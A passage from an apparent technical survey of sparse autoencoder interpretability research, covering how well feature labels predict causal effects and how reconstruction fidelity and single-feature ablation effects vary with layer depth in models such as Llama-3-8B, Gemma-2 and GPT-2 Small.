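Labels that described the inputs better did not describe the output any better. Puri and colleagues found the same pattern when they improved other parts of the procedure. Giving the labelling model 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o as the labelling model raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 and left faithfulness at 0.17.

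The word lists' advantage is plausible because they come from the output side, but the size of the gap is uncertain. FADE runs the steering test only when a label scores at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness, so each row may cover a different set of features. The averages also differ between comparisons, with both kinds of text-based label scoring 0.17 elsewhere in the paper. Scores vary with layer and dictionary width too.

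Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had already split the evaluation of labels into an input side and an output side. Their input score measures whether the feature fires more on texts written to fit the label than on texts written to avoid it. Their output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the concept appear more in the model's writing. According to Puri and colleagues, labels that combined evidence from both sides were more accurate and did better in the causal tests. FADE's clarity test differs in using ordinary sentences as its comparison texts. Puri and colleagues worry that asking a language model to avoid a concept produces unnatural writing.

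### A reference dictionary with known meanings

None of these scores shows how well a good dictionary could do, so a score of 0.2 may mean that the label is wrong or that no single direction controls the concept. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) addresses this by building a dictionary whose features have meanings known in advance.

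The test uses a task that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 Small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Three facts describe each prompt: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The reference dictionary has one vector for each value of each fact. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. Adding a prompt's three vectors to the overall average gives a reconstruction of its activation.

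Makelov and colleagues then run the same tests on the reference dictionary and the SAEs. They measure performance by the *logit difference*, which is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score and averages about 3.3.

*Sufficiency* is a version of substitution fidelity for this task. It is the logit difference with the reconstruction in place, divided by the original logit difference.

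*Necessity* tests what happens without the reconstruction. The researchers replace the activation with the overall average plus the SAE's error, $\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. If the reconstruction held everything relevant to the task, this should do as much damage as using the average alone. The score is

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{error}} - D_{\text{mean}}|}{|D_{\text{orig}} - D_{\text{mean}}|}$$

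where each $D$ is an average logit difference. Suppose the average alone gives 0.3 and the average plus the error gives 0.9. Then necessity is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$, and a fifth of the relevant signal was in the part that the SAE left out. An SAE can pass the sufficiency test and do less well here if the model holds the same information twice and the SAE captures one copy.

Makelov and colleagues use a separate test for labels, which the previous two tests don't involve. They try to edit a fact, such as changing the answer from John to Mary, by removing one SAE feature and adding another. An edit succeeds if the model makes the same prediction as when they insert the activation from a real prompt with the new name. The first method for choosing the two features picks the pair that brings the edited activation closest to the one from the real prompt. The second picks the features whose activity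 best matches the description "the answer is John" or "the answer is Mary", as measured by the F1 score. This score combines the share of a feature's activations that fit the description with the share of fitting prompts on which the feature fires. The second method tests label faithfulness because it works only if the features that fire for a name also control whether the model predicts that name.

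Successful edits could still be trivial, because a dictionary of about 100,000 features could have a separate feature for every combination of names and order. Swapping one of these features for another would replace the whole activation, so Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs controlled the model less well than the reference dictionary did. In the 2025 version, this still held for standard ReLU SAEs, but two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the reference. They did best when the researchers chose features without regard to the features' descriptions. These SAEs were trained on the task's own prompts, and standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse. The experiments used the inputs and outputs of attention heads, so they do not directly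 measure residual-stream SAEs.

### One feature, many effects

A label may also fail because a feature has no single effect to describe. Hoang and colleagues studied this in July 2026 with three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They used a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

Hoang and colleagues first looked for features involved in following patterns in a prompt. In one task, the model reads a list of random words in which a phrase occurs twice, and must repeat the word that followed the phrase the first time. In another, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words. They kept features that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples, which left 4 to 78 features per task and SAE.

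Ablating these features together often reduced accuracy sharply. On the word-pair task, ablating nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine control features with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 93.6% on average. The smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points, for the ReLU SAE on the copying task. In all twelve combinations of task and SAE, accuracy fell more than it did when the controls were ablated. Hoang and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in place throughout, so that error cannot explain the drops.

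They then removed one feature at a time in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. If $v_i$ is the change in context $i$, scaled to length 1, the agreement between $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A value of 1 means that removing the feature always changes the output in the same direction. A value near zero can mean that the changes have nothing in common or that they fall into groups that cancel out, so Hoang and colleagues ran further tests to tell these cases apart.

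Few features in any of the SAEs had one consistent effect. Features involved in copying and rule-following mostly had scattered effects, as one would expect if a feature helps to copy whatever word the prompt contains. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had less scattered effects, but these usually still spread over several directions.

A low faithfulness score can mean that a label is false, or that it correctly describes an operation with no topic. For example, "copies the word that followed an earlier match" could be a correct description of a feature, yet FADE's judge would probably find no shared concept in the steered texts and give it a score near zero. Hoang and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025) for a related distinction between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, and output features, whose effect on the output a person can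 understand. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) likewise looks for features to steer with by measuring how much amplifying each one shifts the next-token probabilities, because a clear meaning does not ensure a useful effect.

### Trying to prove labels wrong

Examples chosen because a feature fires on them can only support a label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, NeurIPS 2025) takes the stricter approach of looking for texts on which the label should fail. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites this paper.

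Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied it to "reasoning features". Researchers often find these by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keeping the features that fire more on the solutions. But such solutions also have a typical vocabulary, and a feature that responds to that vocabulary would pass the same comparison. The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this: a sparsity penalty can favour simple, stable cues over the much more varied content of the reasoning itself.

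One study tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. It first inserted a few words associated with each candidate reasoning feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates fired. For the rest, a language model searched for and found two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages that kept the meaning but did not activate it.

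The paraphrases are the stronger evidence. A feature that fires on an inserted "therefore" might still represent reasoning, if the model treats the word as a sign that an argument has begun. The label is harder to defend when a paraphrase keeps the argument but the feature stops firing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also includes a small steering study, in which changing the features had little effect on benchmark results. These findings cover only features chosen by one kind of comparison for one abstract concept. Labels for simpler patterns, such as apostrophes, may pass the same tests much more often.

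### Attribution scores as a shortcut

Ablating or steering every feature is slow, so researchers often estimate each feature's importance with an attribution method, which divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP, one of the best known, gives each input its average contribution over the possible combinations of the others. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared such estimates with real interventions. It tested importance scores, not labels, but a researcher who uses the scores to decide which labeled features explain an output needs both to be accurate.

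One study used film reviews to test an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. It trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the SAE's activations, and applied SHAP to the classifiers. It then changed features in GPT-2 itself and measured the score of "wonderful" minus the score of "awful".

The largest comparison steered 116 features at the last token. SHAP's rank correlation with the size of the steering effects was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. Its correlations with the direction of the effects, towards "wonderful" or "awful", were $-0.05$ and $-0.16$, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. For the neural network, SHAP and two other attribution methods correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies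 the features that drive the model.

Part of the mismatch comes from the design, because the SHAP values explained the classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2. The SHAP values are exact for the linear classifier, so attribution error cannot explain the weak correlation there. More likely, the classifier relies on information that GPT-2 does not use to choose between those two words. The study covers only one model, layer and task. In repeated random draws of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

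Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the reviews in known ways. When they added a sentence of praise or criticism to a neutral text, SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a review, this fell to 52%, about the same as guessing, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. If so, the SAE's features could contribute to a behaviour even if ablating any single one showed no effect.

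## Layer depth and the fidelity of the reconstruction

Most public suites have an SAE for every layer, so depth is the easiest of the three settings to study. Depth could affect substitution fidelity in either direction. An activation near the input contains little more than the current token and its position, so a sparse code should reconstruct it easily. But an error made there passes through nearly the whole model before it reaches the output, so it can disrupt more of the computation than an error in the last few layers.

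Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found that SAEs at late layers of Llama-3-8B preserved the model's output far better than SAEs at early layers. They express the result as a certificate, an upper limit on the model's loss that they calculate using the SAE.

### A bound that goes through the SAE

The bound is

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

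Here $R(M)$ is the average loss of the unmodified model $M$ on new text, in bits per token. One bit is 0.69 of the natural-log units used so far. The terms on the right are:

- $R(h_G)$, the proxy loss, is the model's loss with the reconstruction in place, when the SAE may use only a fixed pool $G$ of features. The pool contains every feature that ranked among the 64 strongest on at least one token of a calibration text of 2.24 million tokens.
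- $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$, the loss gap, is the average absolute difference between the loss with the original activation and the loss with the reconstruction, this time with the whole dictionary available.
- $\eta$ is the share of new inputs for which the SAE needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the most that two losses can differ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

Loss normally has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average every prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which keeps each loss between 1 and 18 bits.

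The proof starts by bounding the model's loss on any text by the loss with the SAE in place plus the absolute difference between the two losses. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes the loss only when the pool lacks a feature the SAE needs. This happens on a share $\eta$ of inputs and changes the loss by at most $\Delta$.

All three terms are estimates from held-out text, so the bound also includes a margin for sampling error. At layer 30, the terms add up to 7.17 bits, and the margin for 10,000 sequences brings the bound to 7.92. A bound is informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a uniform guess. Measuring the model's loss directly gives a much tighter bound of 5.50 bits from the same number of sequences. The SAE-based bound is useful only as a test of the reconstruction, because it is informative only when the reconstruction does limited damage.

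For comparing layers, the bound provides little information beyond the rise in loss. The proxy loss already includes the rise caused by the reconstruction, and the loss gap adds it again, so the bound is roughly the model's own loss plus twice that rise, plus $\Delta\eta$.

### Results for Llama-3-8B

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested SAEs with 131,072 features at eight of the model's 32 layers, on web text cut into sequences of 32 tokens. The unmodified model had a loss of 5.29 bits. The last column gives the value the bound would approach with unlimited test data.

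| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token as the original | Loss with SAE (bits) | Limit of the bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 26.29 |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 15.15 | 25.24 |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 10.72 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 10.55 |
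| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.17 |

With an SAE at layer 4 or 8, the model does little better than a uniform guess, and its top-ranked token almost never matches the original model's. Fidelity then improves at every step except between layers 24 and 28, where KL divergence rises slightly although the other measures improve.

Multiple-choice tests show a similar trend. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the unmodified model scored 63.4%. It scored 27.3% (close to chance) with the SAE at layer 4 and 58.2% with the SAE at layer 30. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous reference refers to, accuracy was highest with the SAE at layer 24, at 64.6% compared with 61.9% at layer 30.

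The trend across layers matters more than the cut-off between informative and uninformative bounds. The bound at layer 20 is informative, even though the layer's SAE raises the loss by 3.4 bits, which corresponds to an elevenfold fall in the smoothed probability of the correct token. The bound at layer 16 misses the cut-off by less than 0.1 bits, and only because of $\Delta\eta$, which added 0.88 bits because the pool lacked a needed feature on 5.2% of inputs.

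A larger calibration text might have let layer 16 pass. At layer 30, increasing it from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens cut $\eta$ from 24.7% to 0.3%, while the loss with the SAE in place hardly changed. The $\Delta\eta$ term is also very pessimistic, since it treats every missing feature as if it could ruin the prediction. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal dropped all layer-30 features that appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, $\eta$ rose to 89% and the bound became useless, but the loss stayed at 6.21 bits.

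### Local error and amplification

An early layer can score badly because its SAE reconstructs the activation poorly, or because later layers magnify a small error. If an error grows by 10% per layer, it becomes 13 times as large over the 27 layers after layer 4, but only 1.1 times as large over the single layer after layer 30.

To separate the local reconstruction error from its amplification in later layers, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the model forward from each layer twice, once from the original activation and once from the reconstruction. After $h$ more layers, they obtained a distribution from each run's activations and measured the KL divergence between the two. The divergence at $h = 0$ or 1 reflects the local error, and its growth with $h$ reflects amplification.

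The results differed by depth:

- At layers 4 and 8, there was already a clear local error. It grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits.
- At layers 12, 16 and 20, the local error was smaller but accumulated over longer distances.
- At layers 24, 28 and 30, the divergence started low and stayed nearly flat.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that late layers benefit from both better reconstructions and weaker amplification, because the divergence after zero or one further layer differed across layers. If distance to the output were the only cause, that divergence would have been about the same everywhere.

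The split between the two is only approximate. If the intermediate distributions come from applying the model's final output step early, they may be a poor measure of error in the first layers, whose activations are not yet in the form that step requires. The analysis also lacks a comparison with random errors of the same size, like the one Gurnee made for GPT-2 Small. Without it, it is unclear whether Llama's early layers amplify SAE errors in particular or any disturbance of that size.

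### Whether the evaluation caused the collapse

The early-layer scores are far worse than expected from results for other SAEs. Neuronpedia reports a KL divergence of 0.14 bits (0.10 in natural-log units) for a *Gemma Scope* SAE nearly halfway through Gemma-2-2B. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, the divergence is 5.93 bits, about forty times as high. Even at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, it is nearly eight times as high. The models and texts differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

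A likely cause is a rule imposed during evaluation. To treat all models alike, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features on each token. The Llama SAEs, from the research group EleutherAI, are TopK SAEs trained with $K = 192$, so the rule discards two-thirds of the features they normally use to rebuild an activation. These SAEs learned to spread the important information over 192 features, while the Gemma SAE learned to fit it into about 80, so a limit of 64 is not necessarily too small in itself.

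The appendix tries other values of $K$, but only at one layer per model. It reports how many test sequences a stricter version of the bound needs before it becomes informative. (The stricter version has to hold for every possible pool of the same size.)

| $K$ at evaluation | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 774,261 | 4,000 |
| 32 | 61,383 | 2,000 |
| 64 | 5,008 | 2,000 |
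| 128 | 1,008 | 2,000 |

The Llama SAE is much more sensitive to the cap. There are no results for $K = 192$, and the only early-layer results are for $K = 64$, so the appendix cannot show how much of the collapse would remain without the cap.

Some evidence also suggests that the cap is not the only cause. Lieberum and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe SAEs as surprisingly adaptable to different L0s. Agreement was also still 67% at layer 30 under the same cap, so for the cap to be the only cause, it would have to hurt early layers much more. This could happen if those layers amplify the extra error.

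The early-layer SAEs themselves may be weak. At layer 4, 44% of the dictionary never ranked among the top 64 features on any calibration token, compared with 0.3% at layer 30. Those features could be dead, which would suggest a problem in training, or they could fire too weakly to reach the top 64.

Another possible cause is the treatment of special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Lieberum and colleagues exclude these tokens from training and from their averages. When they trained SAEs on the chat-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, they wrapped ordinary documents in the model's chat format and skipped the fixed prefix that opens the user's turn, partly because its activations are much larger than those of other tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal list no such rule among their settings. If an SAE badly reconstructs an extreme activation at the start of a sequence, the error can affect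 every later token that attends to it. With the SAE at layer 12, the model's top prediction was an exclamation mark on two reasoning prompts about different subjects, which is consistent with a general breakdown of this sort.

Short sequences are a less likely cause. In the middle-layer SAEs for Gemma-2-9B that Lieberum and colleagues examined, reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose, so short sequences should make the test easier.

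The overall trend may still be real for these SAEs, but the near-zero scores are weak evidence about Llama-3-8B itself until someone repeats the test with all 192 features.

### Layer curves in other models

The same study found little dependence on depth in GPT-2 Small. The bounds for layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 were close together, so late layers do not always have a strong advantage. However, smaller differences would be hard to see on this scale. At layer 6, the SAE raised the loss by about 0.2 bits, and the bound was about 8.3 bits. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much would raise the bound by only about 0.4 bits.

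*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs at each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with widths of 16K and 65K and target L0s of 80 and 160. With a residual-stream SAE in layer 0 or 1, the model kept most of its original performance. Fidelity dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4, then gradually improved up to the last layer. Variance explained remained substantial throughout, so it would not have revealed the drop.

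He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the first layers encode simple local patterns, layers 2 to 4 mix these patterns in a way that is harder to reconstruct, and deeper representations are more stable. They found a similar curve for the outputs of MLPs, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, and take this as a sign that the model's own computation causes the curve.

Massive activations could also explain the dip, because they can prevent variance explained from reflecting a loss of important information. This is a conjecture, since He, Wang and colleagues did not repeat Delisle and Tan's test of removing the dominant direction.

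The Qwen and Llama curves partly agree in that both improve over the later layers. The Llama study started at layer 4, so it would have missed any good result in the first two layers. But Qwen's recovery began at layer 5, while Llama's scores were still near the floor at layer 8.

*Gemma Scope* shows no comparable collapse. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the rise in loss against L0 for roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and described performance as consistent and smoothly varying. This may be partly because they rescaled each layer's activations to the same mean squared length, which makes the effect of a given sparsity penalty more similar across layers. Without rescaling, the typical size of an activation can differ between layers by orders of magnitude.

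### When variance explained and loss disagree

In the same *Gemma Scope* SAEs, reconstruction can seem worse at late layers when measured by variance explained. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used the 16K-feature dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, choosing the one with an L0 closest to 100 at each of the model's 26 layers. The share of variance left unexplained ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22.

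This is consistent with the Llama results, because variance explained is measured at the SAE's output, while loss and KL divergence also reflect the effect of the error on later layers. An error at layer 0 passes through 25 more layers, compared with three for an error at layer 22. The later reconstruction can therefore miss far more of the variance and still increase loss and KL divergence less. Li and Subramani did not test whether this happens, because they kept the SAE's error in the stream as an error node.

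The figures also come from different kinds of text. Li and Subramani used prompts for six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. Prompts built from a template may vary less than ordinary text, so the same absolute error would be a larger share of the variance. For example, a squared error of 10 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained if the variance is 40, but half if the variance on a narrower set of prompts is 20.

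Training can further weaken the relationship between KL divergence and variance explained. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. The KL term favors errors that have little effect on later layers, so an SAE's KL divergence can improve without a matching gain in variance explained. Comparing a fine-tuned SAE at one layer with an ordinary one at another would confuse the effect of depth with the effect of training.

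Depth therefore has no single effect on fidelity across these models. Late layers often do better when the test measures output, but their advantage ranges from very large to hardly visible, and the first one or two layers can do well too.

### Replacing several layers at once

Following a computation through a model usually requires SAEs at several layers. If a researcher inserts them all in one run, the earlier reconstructions change the activations that each later SAE receives. Single-layer tests don't measure this effect.

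In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied this in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B with two kinds of replacement. In *teacher-forced* replacement, every SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run of the model. In *sequential* replacement, it receives the activation from the modified run.

Poduval and colleagues inserted ordinary SAEs, each with an average of 160 active features, at four, five or seven layers between layers 2 and 26 of Gemma-2-9B. This sequential replacement raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 in natural-log units, which multiplies perplexity by about 5 to 11.

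The damage from several layers is not the sum of the damage from each one. Poduval and colleagues measure the difference as

$$\text{overinteraction} = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell$$

where $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ is the rise in loss when all the SAEs are in place and $\Delta_\ell$ is the rise with only the SAE at layer $\ell$. In Pythia-1.4B, with ordinary SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, the result was strongly negative, especially at low $K$. The joint replacement did less damage than the single-layer results predicted. One plausible reason is that the same information can be lost only once. If an early SAE has already removed something, a later SAE that would also have dropped it does no further harm. Either way, adding up single-layer scores does not predict the fidelity of a multi-layer explanation.

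### Residualised SAEs

SAEs at different layers also learn similar features, because much of the residual stream carries forward from layer to layer. When McDougall and colleagues combined single-layer SAEs as a starting point for a multi-layer model, they found features from different layers that represented nearly the same concept.

Poduval and colleagues propose *residualised SAEs* (ReSAEs), which learn only what is new at each chosen layer. For an earlier layer $a$ and a later layer $b$, the method is:

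1. Fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ so that $A x_a + c$ predicts $x_b$ as well as possible.
2. Train the SAE for layer $b$ on the remainder, $r_b = x_b - (A x_a + c)$.
3. Rebuild the full activation as $\hat{x}_b = A\hat{x}_a + c + \hat{r}_b$, where $\hat{r}_b$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the remainder.

In Gemma-2-9B, this roughly halved the damage from sequential replacement, but loss still rose by 0.74 to 1.09. With teacher forcing, loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the remaining damage came from errors passed between layers.

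On Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs preserved the output better than ordinary SAEs at every $K$ with teacher forcing. In sequential replacement, ReSAEs did better only at $K = 160$ and $K = 320$, and ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest values. Poduval and colleagues think a very sparse code loses too much of the remainder, which the linear map cannot restore.

In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every $K$ (0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 to 0.90), even where they preserved the output better.

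Some of the ReSAE's advantage may come from describing the last layer with more features than an ordinary SAE does. A ReSAE's reconstruction of a later layer includes its reconstructions of the earlier ones, so the fourth layer in the chain uses the active features of all four dictionaries, or about $4K$ per token. An ordinary SAE at that layer uses only $K$. The total across all four layers is the same, but the last reconstruction matters most because it overwrites the whole residual stream. With teacher forcing, the output should depend on that reconstruction alone.

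Better fidelity did not make the features better for every purpose. In Pythia-1.4B at $K = 40$, classifiers that used only five features to recognize properties such as a text's topic reached 87.9% accuracy with ReSAEs and 84.9% with ordinary SAEs. Poduval and colleagues also tried to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue by ablating the features associated with that cue. Ordinary SAEs scored higher in all eight settings, which suggests that ablating ReSAE features more often removed useful information along with the cue.

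Labels for ReSAE features also need to be read differently, because each feature represents something that the linear map from the earlier layer did not predict. If the map already predicts a concept, that concept can be strongly present in the residual stream while no ReSAE feature for it fires at that layer.

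## Layer depth and the effects of single features

Substitution tests replace the whole activation at once, so they don't show whether a particular feature at a layer affects the output. Testing that requires separate ablations at each layer. To judge a feature's label, researchers also need to know what the ablation should change, which is often debatable. The expected change is clearer for a feature that responds to a single word, because researchers can measure that word's score directly.

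*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these *single-token features* in six models, from GPT-2 Small to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, for example, has features for "Manhattan", "triangle" and "sovereign". A feature can also respond to variants of its word, such as "triangular" or "sovereignty".

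### Finding the features

Cho and colleagues used two ways of detecting single-token features. One looks at the 20 tokens that activate a feature most. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, the gap ratio is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

A feature qualifies if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, the same word fills at least 60% of the 20 places, and the token is a complete word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features qualified, 331 of them in layer 0. Neuronpedia's label contained the top token for 64% of these features, compared with 8% of other features.

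This method found almost no single-token features in the *Llama Scope* SAEs. Cho and colleagues blame the switch from TopK to a fixed threshold after training, which changes the distribution of activations. For the ablations, they used a method that needs no activations:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the feature's direction $d_j$ and the embedding of every token, which is the vector the model uses for that token at its input.
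2. Take the most similar token as the feature's target.
3. Calculate the gap ratio again, this time from the two highest similarities.
4. Keep the feature if its gap ratio is in the top 1% for its layer and its similarity to the target is above 0.2. Discard it if the target is whitespace or a special token.

The top-1% rule limits how many features can qualify at any layer, so the counts are weak evidence of how common single-token features are at different depths.

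### The ablation and its controls

Cho and colleagues ran each model on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. Wherever a feature fired, they subtracted $f_j d_j$ from the residual stream and recorded the change in the target token's logit, then averaged the changes. For comparison, they ablated other features of the same SAE with activations of similar size and measured the same logit at the same positions.

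They did this at all 208 available layers across seven combinations of model and SAE suite. At 178 layers, ablating single-token features lowered the target's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. Of the 30 layers without a significant difference, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model tested at full depth.

Many of the significant effects are tiny. In five of the seven combinations, the median drop in the logit was less than 0.01, and a drop of 0.005 reduces the odds of a token by only half a percent. The median drop for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.37, which reduces the odds by about 31%. The size of the effect also varies with the type of word. Across all the models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the features for numbers but only 13% of the features for ordinary nouns.

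The controls are also weak, because there is little reason to expect a randomly chosen feature to affect the score of "Manhattan". In a stricter test at nine layers, Cho and colleagues chose the controls whose directions were closest to the target's embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect at eight of the nine. But at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, these controls lowered the target's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so the direction alone may account for much of the effect there. The matching was also loose, because very few other features have directions as close to a token's embedding as a single-token feature does.

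The choice of logit limits what we can conclude about labels from the results. A model predicts the next token at each position, so if a feature fires on "Manhattan", the test measures whether ablating it makes a *second* "Manhattan" less likely to follow immediately. A reader of the label "the word Manhattan" might more readily expect the feature to affect the scores of "Project" or "Bridge". A feature could strongly affect those scores and still have almost no effect in this test.

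### Damage to the token's own score

In Gemma-2-2B, the damage grew with depth. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average damage was 0.70 for the *Gemma Scope* SAEs and 0.97 for a set of BatchTopK SAEs from the research community. The average damage in the last quarter of the layers was 13 times that in the first quarter for *Gemma Scope*, and 30 times for the BatchTopK SAEs. In Gemma-2-9B, the correlation was 0.81.

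Llama-3.1-8B shows no such growth. The table gives the average change in the target's logit at similar relative depths.

| Depth | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | −0.18 (layer 0) | −0.01 (layer 0) |
| Second layer | −0.23 (layer 1) | −1.83 (layer 1) |
| About a quarter | −0.01 (layer 10) | −0.51 (layer 8) |
| Half | −0.19 (layer 21) | −0.99 (layer 16) |
| About three quarters | −0.31 (layer 31) | −0.41 (layer 24) |
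| Near the end | −0.62 (layer 39) | −0.11 (layer 30) |

Across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the average effect has a rank correlation with depth of about −0.5. The averages for late layers are also based on few features, because the detection method found 328 at layer 1 but only 13 at layer 30 and one at layer 31. Even in Gemma-2-9B, the damage doesn't grow steadily with depth. The first two layers have sizeable effects, the next fifteen all average less than 0.05, and the damage starts to rise only after that.

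### How much a shorter path explains

A late feature could do more damage simply because it is close to the output. Later layers have many opportunities to repair an early edit, for example by recomputing the missing information from other tokens. An edit after the last layer can't be repaired. If $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $t$, and $s$ is the scale of the final normalisation, removing feature $j$ there changes the logit by roughly

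$$\Delta z_t \approx -\frac{f_j\,(d_j \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

In the Gemma models, the detection method almost guarantees that this effect will be substantial. These models use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so a direction close to a token's embedding is also close to $u_t$. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors for input and output, so a direction can match a token's embedding without raising that token's score much. This may be why the damage is so small near the end of that model.

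The method could also select different kinds of feature at different depths. In an early layer, a direction close to the embedding of "Manhattan" probably means that the current token is "Manhattan". In a late layer of a Gemma model, the same direction could mean that the model is about to output "Manhattan", because that direction raises the word's score. Removing the second kind of feature would lower the score more. The correlation with depth would then partly reflect a change in what the features represent.

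Path length doesn't explain all of the Gemma results, either. In Gemma-2-9B, the average damage falls from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.22 at layer 41, even though layer 41 is the last. Differences in activation size could also contribute to the trend. Cho and colleagues matched the controls to the single-token features by activation within each SAE, but edits at different layers can still differ in size.

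The formula could help separate these explanations. Part of an early edit reaches the output directly, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it. Comparing the measured change in the logit with the change the formula predicts for this direct path would show whether the intervening layers counteract the edit or amplify its effect. If the two changes were about equal at every depth, the direct path would explain how the effect varies with depth.

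### Disruption of later layers

Features in early layers seem more important when the test measures changes in the layers between the edit and the output. Cho and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate activation into token scores as if it had come from the last layer. They ablated a feature at one layer and recorded how these scores changed at every later layer.

Ablating features in the first quarter of the layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as ablating those in the last quarter, depending on the Gemma model and SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between depth and disruption was −0.65. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features act mainly through later layers, while late features shape the output directly.

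Much of this difference could arise because early edits have more later layers to disrupt, which would produce a larger total even if they changed each layer by the same amount. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. Three of the four ratios that Cho and colleagues report are below nine, and the fourth, for the BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, is 16. In most of these cases, early features may therefore cause no more disruption per later layer than late ones.

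The two profiles are compatible because a feature can change many intermediate activations without much effect on one particular logit. For a researcher choosing features to ablate, a small effect on the expected word is therefore weaker evidence of irrelevance at an early layer than at a late one.

### Labels for neurons at four depths

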